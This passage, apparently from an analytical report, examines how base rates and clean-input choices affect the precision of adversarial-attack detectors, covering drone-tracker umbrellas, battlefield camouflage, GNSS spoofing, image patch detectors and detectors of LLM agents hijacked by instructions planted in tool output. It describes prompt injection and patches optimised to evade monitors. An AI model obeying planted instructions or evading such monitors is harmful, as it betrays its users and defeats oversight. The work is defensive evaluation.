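| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m (net-gun range) | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
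|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 8 of 10 |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones. Still, the attack worked outdoors, on drones anyone can buy, and without inside knowledge of them. This is consistent with the desert result, because an umbrella a few metres from a camera takes up far more of the image than a four-foot patch seen from 400 feet.

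The umbrella also complicates the question of what a clean input is. Xie and colleagues adapted a published attack detector, VOGUES, to the tracking task. On average it had an alarm rate of 3.7% in ordinary tracking, 66% when the person carried an ordinary umbrella, and 52% when the person carried an umbrella designed to evade detection. If the clean inputs are people without umbrellas, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 14. If they are people with umbrellas, the ratio is 0.8, and an alarm makes an attack slightly less likely. (The team had to rebuild part of VOGUES, so the original might do better.)

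None of these trials measures how often attacks occur. The base rate in the FlyTrap flights was 100% because the researchers attacked every time. Success rates are only indirect evidence of frequency, since they indicate where an opponent would find an attack worthwhile. These trials suggest that an attack is more likely to be worthwhile against a small drone at short range than against a surveillance aircraft.

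### Deception on the battlefield

Photographs from late May 2026 onward confirm the zebra stripes on Russian trucks, and Newdick describes a second design of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint's purpose is inferred, though the inference is reasonable. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) traces the claim about AI-guided drones to pro-Russian bloggers and quotes the drone-warfare researcher James Patton Rogers, who thinks the paint is almost certainly meant to complicate drone targeting. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

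Nobody has shown publicly that the paint has saved a truck, and nobody has published the share of trucks that carry it.

An older case has a little more support. Around August 2023, Russia began covering the wings of bombers and strike aircraft with tyres. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark is evidence that the tyres affect models, but not that they caused any missile to miss. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, which RFE/RL describes as an attempt to lure missiles onto empty concrete.

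These reports mention no patch optimised against a particular model, but that is only weak evidence that opponents don't use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders are badly placed to detect attacks that hide objects, because these attacks are designed to go unnoticed. Photographers are drawn to a striped truck but might mistake a good patch for a tarpaulin.

There have also been few machines for such attacks to fool. Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have increasingly focused on drones that can lock on to a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But human operators still flew battlefield drones remotely in July 2026, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The laboratory expects such camouflage to become common as AI takes over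 more of the work.

Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, told RFE/RL that a person can easily recognize a truck despite the paint. Newdick adds that striped trucks are more conspicuous to human eyes than plain ones, and that Ukraine could teach its drones to look for the pattern. Russia therefore has reason to use the paint mainly where few people are watching. If it does, the base rate could be substantial on some roads behind the front and close to zero elsewhere, so an average over the whole war would be inaccurate for both.

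For an air-defence radar, the base rate of attacks must be far higher if it includes Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones than if it includes only optimised attacks.

### Satellite navigation, where the rate is measurable

Aircraft automatically record the loss of a satellite signal, so an attack can enter the statistics even if no pilot reports it. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects these records from more than 300 operators. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 in 2023, 56 in 2024 and a provisional 57 in 2025. A flight can presumably lose the signal more than once, so the share of flights affected in 2025 is probably somewhat below 5.7%.

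This average hides large regional differences. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, notes that satellite navigation works smoothly on most flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) reports that interference occurs regularly, particularly at the edges of conflict zones.

The six governments found interference on 27.4% of flights in the Baltic region in April 2025, and on more than 42% in some areas. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* lists Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov as the origins. The Council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, considered the governments' paper in June 2025. Latvia registered 379 cases from January to April 2026, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

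The problem may be worse further south. Long-haul operators report interference on almost every flight from Europe to the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, according to the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of an *Aviation Week* article. RTÉ cites reports of suspected spoofing on more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

Most of these figures combine spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the satellite signal instead of falsifying it. Pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving a signal, so an attack detector adds little. But a spoofed receiver can display a wrong position without warning. IATA's data programme is still developing a way to measure spoofing separately.

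Incident reports distinguish spoofing from jamming, but they miss many incidents. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, and the RNT Foundation quotes a belief that the true number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. Spoofing appears to be growing faster than jamming. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) puts the increase since 2023 at 193% for spoofing and 67% for jamming.

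Some signal losses involve no opponent. IATA lists solar storms, reflections from buildings and malfunctioning broadcast stations among the causes, though it regards military forces as the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

Even after a heavy discount for all this, the base rate is high enough that most of a detector's alarms could be true. Suppose a detector made one decision per flight and had the drone detector's error rates, 95% detection and 1% false positives. If every affected flight in the Baltic region in April 2025 had received false signals, 97% of its alarms would have been true. If only one in ten affected flights had, 73% would have been true, provided that jamming alone did not set the detector off more often than ordinary flying does. The drone detector's precision was 1.6% with the same error rates.

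### When the opponent chooses the rate

A measured base rate can go out of date quickly. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026) cites a count by the aviation group OPSGROUP showing that spoofing and jamming incidents worldwide rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 a day that August.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender who discovers a patch attack can easily retrain the model against it, so the attack may work only once. An opponent with a good patch would therefore do well to save it for an important battle. A defender who estimated the base rate from the months of patrols before that battle would get zero.

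The base rate may also depend on the detector. Suppose an opponent decides whether to attack each input, and the defender decides whether to answer each alarm. Game theorists call this kind of model an inspection game. By the cost rule, answering an alarm is worthwhile when the odds that it is true exceed C/L.

If attacks are common enough to push the odds above C/L, the defender answers every alarm, and the opponent is caught too often and cuts back. If attacks are rarer, the defender ignores the alarms and the opponent attacks more. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour only when the defender is exactly indifferent between answering and ignoring. The odds after an alarm are the prior odds times D/F, so indifference requires:

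odds of attack = (F / D) × (C / L)

A false-positive rate of 1%, a detection rate of 95% and a C/L of 1/100 give odds of 1:9,500. At those odds, precision is C / (C + L), or 1/101.

The opponent must also be indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Suppose the opponent gains G from an unanswered attack and loses K from an answered one, and the defender answers a share r of alarms. If D is the probability that an attack raises an alarm, an attack draws a response with probability r × D, and the opponent breaks even when r = G / [D × (G + K)]. If G and K are equal, the defender answers about 53% of alarms, chosen at random so that the opponent cannot predict which.

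The table applies the model to the drone's 360,000 images, treating each image as a separate decision.

| Situation | Odds of attack | Attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, L = 100C | 1:9,500 | 38 | 3,600 | 1% |
| False-positive rate cut to 0.1% | 1:95,000 | 4 | 360 | 1% |
| Detection rate raised to 99% | 1:9,900 | 36 | 3,600 | 1% |
| Response half as costly, L = 200C | 1:19,000 | 19 | 3,600 | 0.5% |
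| Response as costly as the loss it prevents, L = C | 1:95 | 3,750 | about 3,560 | 50% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold makes both attacks and false alarms ten times rarer, so 99% of alarms would still be false. Reducing the burden of responding to an alarm lowers precision, because the opponent must attack less often to keep the defender from responding to every alarm. A detector can therefore have low precision in service and still be deterring attacks. A base rate inferred from one detector's alarm counts also may not hold once the defender installs a better one.

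*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models a related problem and assumes that hackers make up a low proportion of a system's users. Its waiting-time policy comes from stochastic dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty. Unlike an inspection game, the model covers only the defender's decisions, so hackers do not become rarer when the detector improves.

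The inspection game also lets the opponent react, which requires strong assumptions. The opponent must know the detector's error rates and the defender's costs and be able to adjust, and the defender's response must work. Real opponents will know the error rates and costs only roughly, so the figure of 1 in 9,500 is not a forecast.

The opponent must also lose something by being caught. With a detection rate of 95%, if K is less than 1/19 of G, the opponent gains on average from attacking even when the defender answers every alarm, and so will attack at every opportunity. Paint and simple decoys may come close to this case, since they are cheap and the opponent loses little when a defender recognises them. An optimised patch takes more work and may be useless once the defender has retrained the model, so its K is larger. On this reasoning, cheap deception would be common and optimised patches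 rare. This fits the scattered reports from Ukraine, though they are too limited to test it.

The game does not apply to airliners. CANSO notes that civil operators are not the direct targets of the interference and are affected mostly because they fly over or near conflict zones. A military unit that broadcasts false signals to divert drones has no reason to stop when an airline buys a better detector, so the base rate for airline flights can stay high however well their crews respond to alarms.

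## Laboratory tests of attack detectors on images

Of the three quantities in the precision formula, a laboratory can measure the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F, but an opponent sets the base rate. Few published tests of detectors for manipulated images report both D and F. Many report only F1, accuracy or AUROC, often for a test set in which at least half of the images contain a patch.

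### What an F1 of 0.999 implies

An early test on overhead images came from IQT Labs, the research group of an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) tested whether a patch that hides an object from a detector is itself easy to find. He digitally pasted ten published patches onto 1,667 satellite image tiles and trained a detector to recognise them. The detector achieved an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 other images.

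The score of 0.999 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Neither can exceed 1, so both must have been at least 0.998 on this test set. Misses and false alarms together came to about two for every 1,000 patches found.

F1 does not determine the false-positive rate, because its formula leaves out clean images that the detector correctly passes. Van Etten does not report how many of the 1,029 images had no patch. Suppose each patched image carried one patch and every error was a false alarm on a clean image. If half the images were clean, the false-positive rate was about 0.2%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 33%. If only one in ten was clean, the false-positive rate was nearly 2%, and precision at the same base rate would be about 5%. If every image had a patch, the test did not measure false alarms on clean images.

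Van Etten then tried to make patches that were harder to find. He produced 24 of varying size, colour and transparency to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, and trained a new patch detector on ten of them. The patch detector's F1 averaged 0.68 over all 24. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on vehicles with no patch, so most patches were easier to find than the vehicles they were meant to hide.

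The patch detector averaged 0.75 on the ten patches it was trained on and 0.73 on twelve of the fourteen unfamiliar ones. It scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on the other two, both greyscale. False alarms can't explain scores this low, because the detector scored 0.89 with other patches on the same images. It must have missed the greyscale patches more than nine times in ten. One of them also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the set, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 from 0.55 to 0.25.

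Van Etten's explanation is that the greyscale patches looked too different from the coloured training patches. That explanation may be incomplete, because two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names, and the detector found both easily.

### SpaNN and its rivals

*SpaNN* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects patches using activity inside the network under attack. A patch tends to produce a dense cluster of strongly active neurons in the network's first layer. Older detectors use a single activity threshold to decide which neurons are important, so an opponent can design a patch with that threshold in mind. SpaNN tries 20 thresholds, measures how the clusters change from one to the next, and passes the resulting curves to a small neural network that produces a score.

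The team compared it with four other defences. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches. Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of visual disorder. Themis covers suspicious areas and checks whether the network's output changes, while Object Seeker covers large parts of the image in turn and checks whether hidden objects appear. The test images came from four public collections: INRIA (photographs of people), Pascal VOC (everyday objects), ImageNet (a large set for image classification) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images, also for classification). Half the images in each test were clean. The table gives accuracy for single patches that had fooled the network, with each detector at its best setting.

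| Test images | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | Object Seeker | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 90% | 88% | 69% | 67% | 66% |
| Pascal VOC | 86% | 80% | 65% | 58% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 97% | 98% | 89% | not applicable | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 95% | 90% | not applicable | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%, so several of these defences are weak detectors, although Jedi, Themis and Object Seeker were designed mainly to undo attacks, not to report them. SpaNN's lead is larger for patches that failed to change the network's output. On ImageNet, SpaNN still scored 96% on these patches, while Themis fell to 59% and Jedi to 50%, because both rely on the output changing. A failed attack is less urgent, but a commander would probably still want to know about it.

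Victorica and colleagues plot false-positive rates but tabulate only accuracy. On a balanced test set, the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed add up to twice the error rate. For SpaNN on INRIA this sum is 19.7%, or 13 errors on 66 clean and 66 patched images. The false-positive rate was therefore between zero, if all 13 errors were misses, and 19.7%, if all were false alarms. At 19.7%, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 0.5%. The researchers describe the false-positive rate as very low, which suggests that most errors were misses, but even one false alarm on 66 clean images is a rate of 1.5%.

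*Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) gives a firmer limit on the false-alarm rate F. It combines the same kind of detector with a repair stage, which paints over the suspicious parts of a flagged image and runs the network again. The paper reports the share of clean images for which the defence made the network's output wrong. Saliuitl repairs only the images it flags, so each of these errors was a false alarm, and their share is a minimum for F. In the single-patch tests it was 1.5% on INRIA, 2.9% on Pascal VOC, 0.7% on ImageNet and 0.08% on CIFAR-10. The true false-alarm rates may be higher, since some repairs to clean images presumably do no harm.

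Victorica and colleagues recognise the base-rate problem. They write that in realistic use the vast majority of inputs would carry no patch, which makes it extremely important not to spoil clean ones. But they report the best threshold for each test, and rank results by the share of attacked images rescued minus the share of clean images spoiled. That gives the two shares equal weight, which suits a world with as many patched images as clean ones. On Pascal VOC, Saliuitl rescued 54% of attacked images. With 999 clean images for each attacked one, it would spoil about 54 clean images per rescue. (Jedi, which attempts a repair on every image, spoiled 45% of the clean ones.)

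The SpaNN team also used a public benchmark called GAP. Of its two harder parts, one contains 828 patched images and 22 clean ones, and the other contains 584 patched images and 16 clean ones. A program that flagged every image would have a precision of 97% on either part. The researchers attribute the abrupt jumps in their false-positive curves to the small number of clean images.

### A probe inside a robot's control model

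In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a patch is in view. When the probe raises an alarm, the system dampens one internal feature that responds to patches. The researchers decided that no more than 2% of clean frames should raise an alarm and set the threshold on separate data to achieve that, a sensible step missing from the other tests.

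The main test consisted of 500 simulated runs in which a patch appeared either three or ten times, for ten frames each time. With three appearances, the probe caught 82% of patched frames and flagged 0.39% of clean ones, for a precision of 92.7%. With ten, it caught 85% and flagged 0.71%, for a precision of 96.5%.

Multiplying the odds after an alarm by F/D gives the prior odds, so the base rate in each test can be calculated from these figures. Patched frames made up about 5.7% of the total with three appearances and 18.5% with ten. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was lower with ten appearances, about 120 against 210, but precision was still higher because patched frames were more common.

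In a further test by Horiba and colleagues, the probe flagged every frame with the type of optimised patch it had been trained on, every frame with a patch of random noise, and 1.47% of clean frames. They report a precision of 98.55% for the noise patches, which is what a balanced test set would give (1 / 1.0147). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probe's precision would be 6.4%.

The printed precision for the optimised patch, 99.62%, is inconsistent with the other results. The detection and false-positive rates for this patch are the same as for noise, and at those rates precision would be that high only if 79% of the frames contained patches. The same 99.62% is printed for another probe, trained on pictures of a robot gripper, that wrongly flags 9.45% of clean frames. In that case, 96% of the frames would have to contain patches. The precision figures for all the other patch types fit a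 set in which half the frames contain patches, so the repeated figure is probably a copying error, and the correct values would be 98.55% and 91.4%.

The probe trained on optimised patches caught only 5.7% of white patches and 2.2% of black ones. The gripper picture was not optimised either, yet it did more damage than the optimised patch. The undefended robot completed 54% of its tasks with neither image in view, 26% when the optimised patch appeared ten times, and 4.4% when the gripper picture did. This agrees with the RAND team's suspicion that crude deception can rival the sophisticated kind. Missing the white and black patches may still matter little if they do no harm.

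Horiba and colleagues also measured the harm from false alarms. Leaving the dampening on permanently cut the robot's success in clean runs from 54% to 35%, but success in clean runs did not fall when the probe triggered the dampening. With a second model, SmolVLA, success in clean runs fell from 41.4% to 36.6% even when the probe triggered the dampening, and success under attack rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. On those figures, the defence would improve SmolVLA's overall success only if an opponent attacked more than about three-quarters of runs. Differences of a few points over 500 runs could partly be chance, but a defence can clearly do more harm than good when attacks are rare.

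### AutoDetect and the shortage of military images

TNO's AutoDetect is the only one of these detectors built for military images, though its purpose is to find patches in poisoned training data. Liezenga and colleagues tested it on two civilian collections, COCO and Pascal VOC, and on MilCivVeh, a set of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks that they compiled from public sources. They copied every test image and blended a patch into the copy at a random position, so half the images were manipulated. The patch measured 25 by 25 pixels in an image of 320 by 320, or about 0.6% of the area.

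AutoDetect's AUROC was 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on Pascal VOC and 0.941 on the military images. PAD, a published method for locating patches, scored 0.902 on the military images but only 0.633 on COCO. Several methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than chance on COCO, probably because they rely on all normal images looking alike.

Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold, may not represent real-world performance. They also report 95% accuracy on Pascal VOC at one threshold, so the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed add up to 10%. If the two rates are equal, the detection rate (D) is 95%, the false-positive rate (F) is 5%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 1.9%.

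A high base rate is more realistic for AutoDetect's own purpose, however, because the poisoning attack that the team studied needed a large share of the training data. When they poisoned 20% of the images, at most 10% of the later attacks succeeded, and the success rate approached or passed one half only when they poisoned 40%. With 30% of the data poisoned and the same even split of errors, 89% of AutoDetect's alarms would be true. The low figure applies when someone uses the detector on a live camera feed instead of on training data.

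Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that their set of military images is small, shows vehicles large in the frame, and consists mostly of ground views, whereas many military uses need aerial views. The patches were digital, and it is not known whether AutoDetect would detect printed ones as well. The team calls for large, representative military datasets, ideally with physical patches photographed in operational settings, and suggests trying an existing civilian set of physical patches in the meantime.

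### Precision at lower base rates

The table recalculates precision for the main tests above that have both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, or limits on them. The rows for Saliuitl are upper limits because they assume that it detects every attack and raises false alarms only on the clean images it spoiled. The rows for the robot probes use the corrected precision figures.

| Test | Share of images manipulated | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | At 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
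|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot probe, three appearances | 5.7% | 82% | 0.39% | 93% | 68% | 17% | 2.1% |
| Robot probe, ten appearances | 18.5% | 85% | 0.71% | 96% | 55% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Robot probe, optimised or noise patch | 50% | 100% | 1.47% | 99% | 41% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Robot probe, white patch | 50% | 5.7% | 1.47% | 80% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Gripper probe, gripper picture | 50% | 100% | 9.45% | 91% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
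| Saliuitl, ImageNet, one patch | 50% | up to 100% | 0.7% or more | up to 99% | up to 59% | up to 12% | up to 1.4% |
| Saliuitl, Pascal VOC, one patch | 50% | up to 100% | 2.9% or more | up to 97% | up to 26% | up to 3.3% | up to 0.3% |
| SpaNN, main tests | 50% | graph only | graph only | not given | – | – | – |
| SpaNN, GAP benchmark | 97% | graph only | graph only | not given | – | – | – |
| AutoDetect | 50% | not given | not given | not given | – | – | – |
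| IQT Labs, satellite tiles | not given | at least 99.8% | not given | at least 99.8% | – | – | – |

At 1 in 1,000, even the best row has nearly five false alarms for every true one. That row has one of the lower detection rates in the table. The probe that misses 18% of patched frames is more believable, when it does raise an alarm, than the same probe in the test where it missed none, because its false-positive rate was almost four times lower. For most alarms to be true at 1 in 1,000, the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.1%, and none of these tests demonstrates a rate that low. (Saliuitl's 0.08% on CIFAR-10 is only a minimum.)

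Researchers sometimes accept much higher false-positive rates. *AtPatch* (2026) describes a detector for backdoor triggers, patterns that an opponent has taught a network to respond to by poisoning its training data. The detector missed at most 0.6% of manipulated cases, and its false-positive rate, described as low, was between 2.0% and 9.9%. If 1 in 1,000 cases were manipulated, about 1% to 5% of its alarms would be correct. These rates are for attention maps, internal records of which parts of an image the network weighs most heavily, so the false-positive rate per image could be higher if one image produces several maps.

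### What recalculation cannot correct

Laboratory scores can overstate a detector's value in the field for three reasons. The test may contain too many attacks, which inflates the base rate b. Its clean images may be too easy, which lowers the false-alarm rate F. Its attacks may resemble those used to develop the detector, which raises the detection rate D. Recalculating precision with a more realistic b corrects only the first problem, because F and D still come from the laboratory.

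If the clean images in a test are too easy, the measured false-positive rate, F, will be too low. None of these tests used clean images from military operations, and the robot probe's came from a simulator, where its F still varied between 0.39% and 1.47%. If F were 14.7% in service, ten times the highest simulator figure, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall from 6.4% to 0.7%. F could rise in service if an innocent object in the scene had a texture like that of the random-noise patches. Horiba and colleagues counted those patches as attacks, so flagging all of them was a success, but the same behaviour would produce a false alarm in every frame showing the object. This is why it matters to test on hard negatives, which are clean images that resemble attacks.

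Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, offer limited reassurance about poor image quality. They added three kinds of artificial noise to both clean and patched test images, and one detector's accuracy on familiar patches fell by only two or three percentage points. But clean images can be difficult for reasons other than noise, and the experiment did not include anything like a camouflage net or a caged tank.

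The same study has the clearest measurements of how well detectors identify unfamiliar attacks. Kumar and Agarwal trained each detector on clean images and images with one type of patch, then tested it on either that patch or nine others. The best combination of image encoder and classifier was 99% accurate on the familiar patch. That type of classifier was among those whose accuracy fell most on unfamiliar patches, where the best combination was 80% accurate on COCO and 77% on ImageNet. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the near-perfect scores "can provide a false sense of security".

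The combination that did best on unfamiliar patches had been about 97% accurate on familiar ones from COCO. Both tests used the same detector and clean images, so the false-positive rate cannot have changed and the whole drop in accuracy must come from missed attacks. If the tests used equal numbers of patched and clean images, the detection rate on unfamiliar patches was between 60% and 66%. A loss of that size lowers the odds that an alarm is true by about a third, far less than a tenfold rise in false positives would. The greater harm is that the detector misses a third or more of the attacks.

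SpaNN shows a similar pattern. Victorica and colleagues trained it on patches from one published method and used a different, more natural-looking patch for their main tests on INRIA and Pascal VOC. Counting successful and failed attacks together, its accuracy on Pascal VOC was about 96% for the kind of patch it was trained on and 85% for the new one. That is good for an unfamiliar patch, but the sum of its missed-attack and false-positive rates rose from about 9% to 30%.

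A detector may work well only on familiar attacks even if it never trained on any. AutoDetect learns only from ordinary images, but it averages its reconstruction error over slices of the image, and Liezenga and colleagues made the slices the same size as the patch. With 25-pixel slices, AutoDetect's AUROC on COCO was 0.965 for 25-pixel patches, 0.802 for 20-pixel patches and 0.527, barely better than chance, for 15-pixel patches. The team notes that very small patches may be too weak to poison a model. Still, an opponent in the field would choose the patch's size, and its apparent size would change with the camera's distance.

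An opponent who knows the detector can also design a patch to evade it. Victorica and colleagues simulated this by giving the attacker full access to SpaNN and optimising patches both to hide people and to get a low detection score. The more weight the attacker put on evasion, the less often SpaNN raised an alarm, but the patches' ability to hide people fell faster. This trade-off would favour the defender if it held generally, but Van Etten's greyscale patches give reason to doubt that it does. The patch that hid vehicles best also evaded the patch detector almost completely, although he had not optimised it to do so.

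## Experiments that vary the attack rate or the clean inputs

Tests of image detectors rarely vary the attack rate or the clean images while keeping the detector the same. Researchers have done this for other detection tasks, mainly in computer security and the recognition of AI-generated images, but not with a military sensor. Their findings about the attack rate apply exactly to military sensors, because they follow from the precision formula, which holds for any detector. The error rates they measured do not apply. Their results on clean inputs show that a detector's false-positive rate can differ several-fold between kinds of clean input, but the size of the difference for cameras or radar must be measured separately.

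### Hijacked software agents

A software agent built on a large language model carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a mail client or a web browser, and reading what they return. An attacker can plant instructions in the returned text, which the agent may then follow. Some detectors look for signs of this in the trace, the log of the agent's tool calls.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In test sets with both normal and anomalous data, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the data. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. The team found the papers through targeted searches and may have missed some.

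They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces. The test set held 831 hijacked traces and 825 clean ones, including 225 hard negatives. They set each threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked traces in separate training data. The figures in the table are for a hijacking rate of 2% of sessions.

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
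|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Behaviour and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 24% |
| Full text of the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | 15 | 100% |

If 20 of every 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 catches about 15 of them and flags 188 of the 980 clean ones, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. On the test set, where half the traces were hijacked, about 80% of its alarms were true. The next detector's AUROC is only slightly higher. It misses more attacks, but its precision is three times as high because it flags far fewer clean traces.

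The result in the last row does not show that the problem is solved, because the full-text detector had learned quirks of the program that wrote the traces. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training traces and under 5% of hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a second collection that contains recordings of real agent runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.520 and it flagged nothing. Even without this flaw, 825 clean traces would be too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. The team estimates that the true rate could be about 0.4%, which would give a precision of only about 15% if one session in 1,000 were hijacked.

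### Reweighting instead of discarding attacks

To get these precisions, Abbasi and colleagues did not need a test set with 2% attacks. They measured the detection rate D and the false-positive rate F on all the traces and put them into the usual precision formula with b = 0.02. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give an equivalent version that works directly on the counts:

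adjusted precision = (w₁ × true alarms) / (w₁ × true alarms + w₀ × false alarms)

Here w₁ is the real base rate divided by the base rate in the test, and w₀ is the real share of clean inputs divided by their share in the test. Hijacked traces made up 50.2% of the test set, so at a real rate of 2% each one counts as 0.040 of a trace and each clean one as 1.97. The second detector's 641 true alarms then count as 25.5 and its 158 false alarms as 311, so 7.6% of its alarms are true, as shown in the table.

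An earlier version of the study reached the target attack rate by discarding hijacked traces. With 825 clean traces, a 2% attack rate allows only about 17 of the 831 hijacked traces, and the result depends heavily on which 17 are kept. Reweighting uses all 831 at every base rate. For the second detector at 2%, discarding traces gave a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide as reweighting did.

Like the recalculations for image detectors, it corrects only the base rate and takes D and F from the test.

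### Changing the clean inputs

F can change greatly with the choice of clean inputs. At the same threshold, the second detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary clean traces and 38.7% of hard negatives. The table gives this detector's precision for three mixtures of clean traces. The 2% column comes from the study, and the other columns are calculated from the same rates.

| Clean traces | 0.1% hijacked | 1% | 2% | 10% |
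|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.7% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 42% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test | 0.4% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 31% |
| Hard negatives only | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 18% |

Changing the mixture of clean images raises precision at a 2% attack rate from 3.9% to 11.7%, with the detector, threshold and attacks unchanged. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends on the mix of clean cases as much as on the attack rate. This slightly overstates the effect of the mix, since going from 1% to 10% attacks changes precision more than any change of mixture does. For a drone camera, the assumed attack rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would matter more than a threefold error from the clean images. However, before a war, a developer can do something about the clean images but not the attack rate.

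Any mixture can be worked out from the separate rates. If a share h of clean inputs are hard negatives, then

F = (1 − h) × F(ordinary) + h × F(hard)

The umbrella trials with person-following drones suggest that the gap can be much wider for cameras. The adapted detector's alarm rate was 3.7% in ordinary tracking and 66% when the person carried an ordinary umbrella. If one person in ten had an umbrella, the overall false-positive rate would be about 10%, nearly three times the rate without umbrellas. A camouflage net or an anti-drone cage could similarly raise a patch detector's false-positive rate, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of this.

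Failed attacks are also hard to classify. The second detector flagged 22% of traces in which an attacker had planted instructions but the agent had not followed them. Abbasi and colleagues left these traces out of the precision figures. A patch that fails to hide a tank is still a manipulated input, so a military tester would have to decide whether an alarm about it counts as a true alarm, and publish that decision.

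Unfamiliar clean inputs raised false positives even more than hard negatives did. The team hid the tool names from the detectors at test time to imitate an agent whose tools are all new. The false-positive rate of the third detector, which reads the order of the tools, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would then be at most 2.7%, even if it caught every attack. Retraining with a fifth of the tool names randomly hidden largely fixed this, and the false-positive rate stayed between about 5% and 7% however many names were hidden in the test. An image detector faces a loosely similar problem when it encounters new terrain or a new type of vehicle. Varied training images might help it too, but this experiment can't show that they would.

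Another detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, was not trained on either collection. It uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of hijacked traces in AgentDojo and 87% in AgentDrift, but it also flagged 3.8% of clean traces in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A buyer who saw only the AgentDojo result would expect about two false alarms for each true one, but would get more than seventeen on traces like AgentDrift's.

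### Equal accuracy, unequal precision

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces. Their ensemble, which combines the scores of several detectors, was 94.7% accurate, the same as its best member. They also tested a version of the ensemble refitted to these faces. The refitted version's errors and its precision at 1% can be calculated from its published scores.

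| Detector | Real faces flagged | Generated faces missed | Precision at 50% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 7 | 99 | 99% | 57% | 11% |
| Ensemble | 66 | 40 | 94% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Refitted ensemble | 20 | 19 | 98% | 33% | 4.7% |

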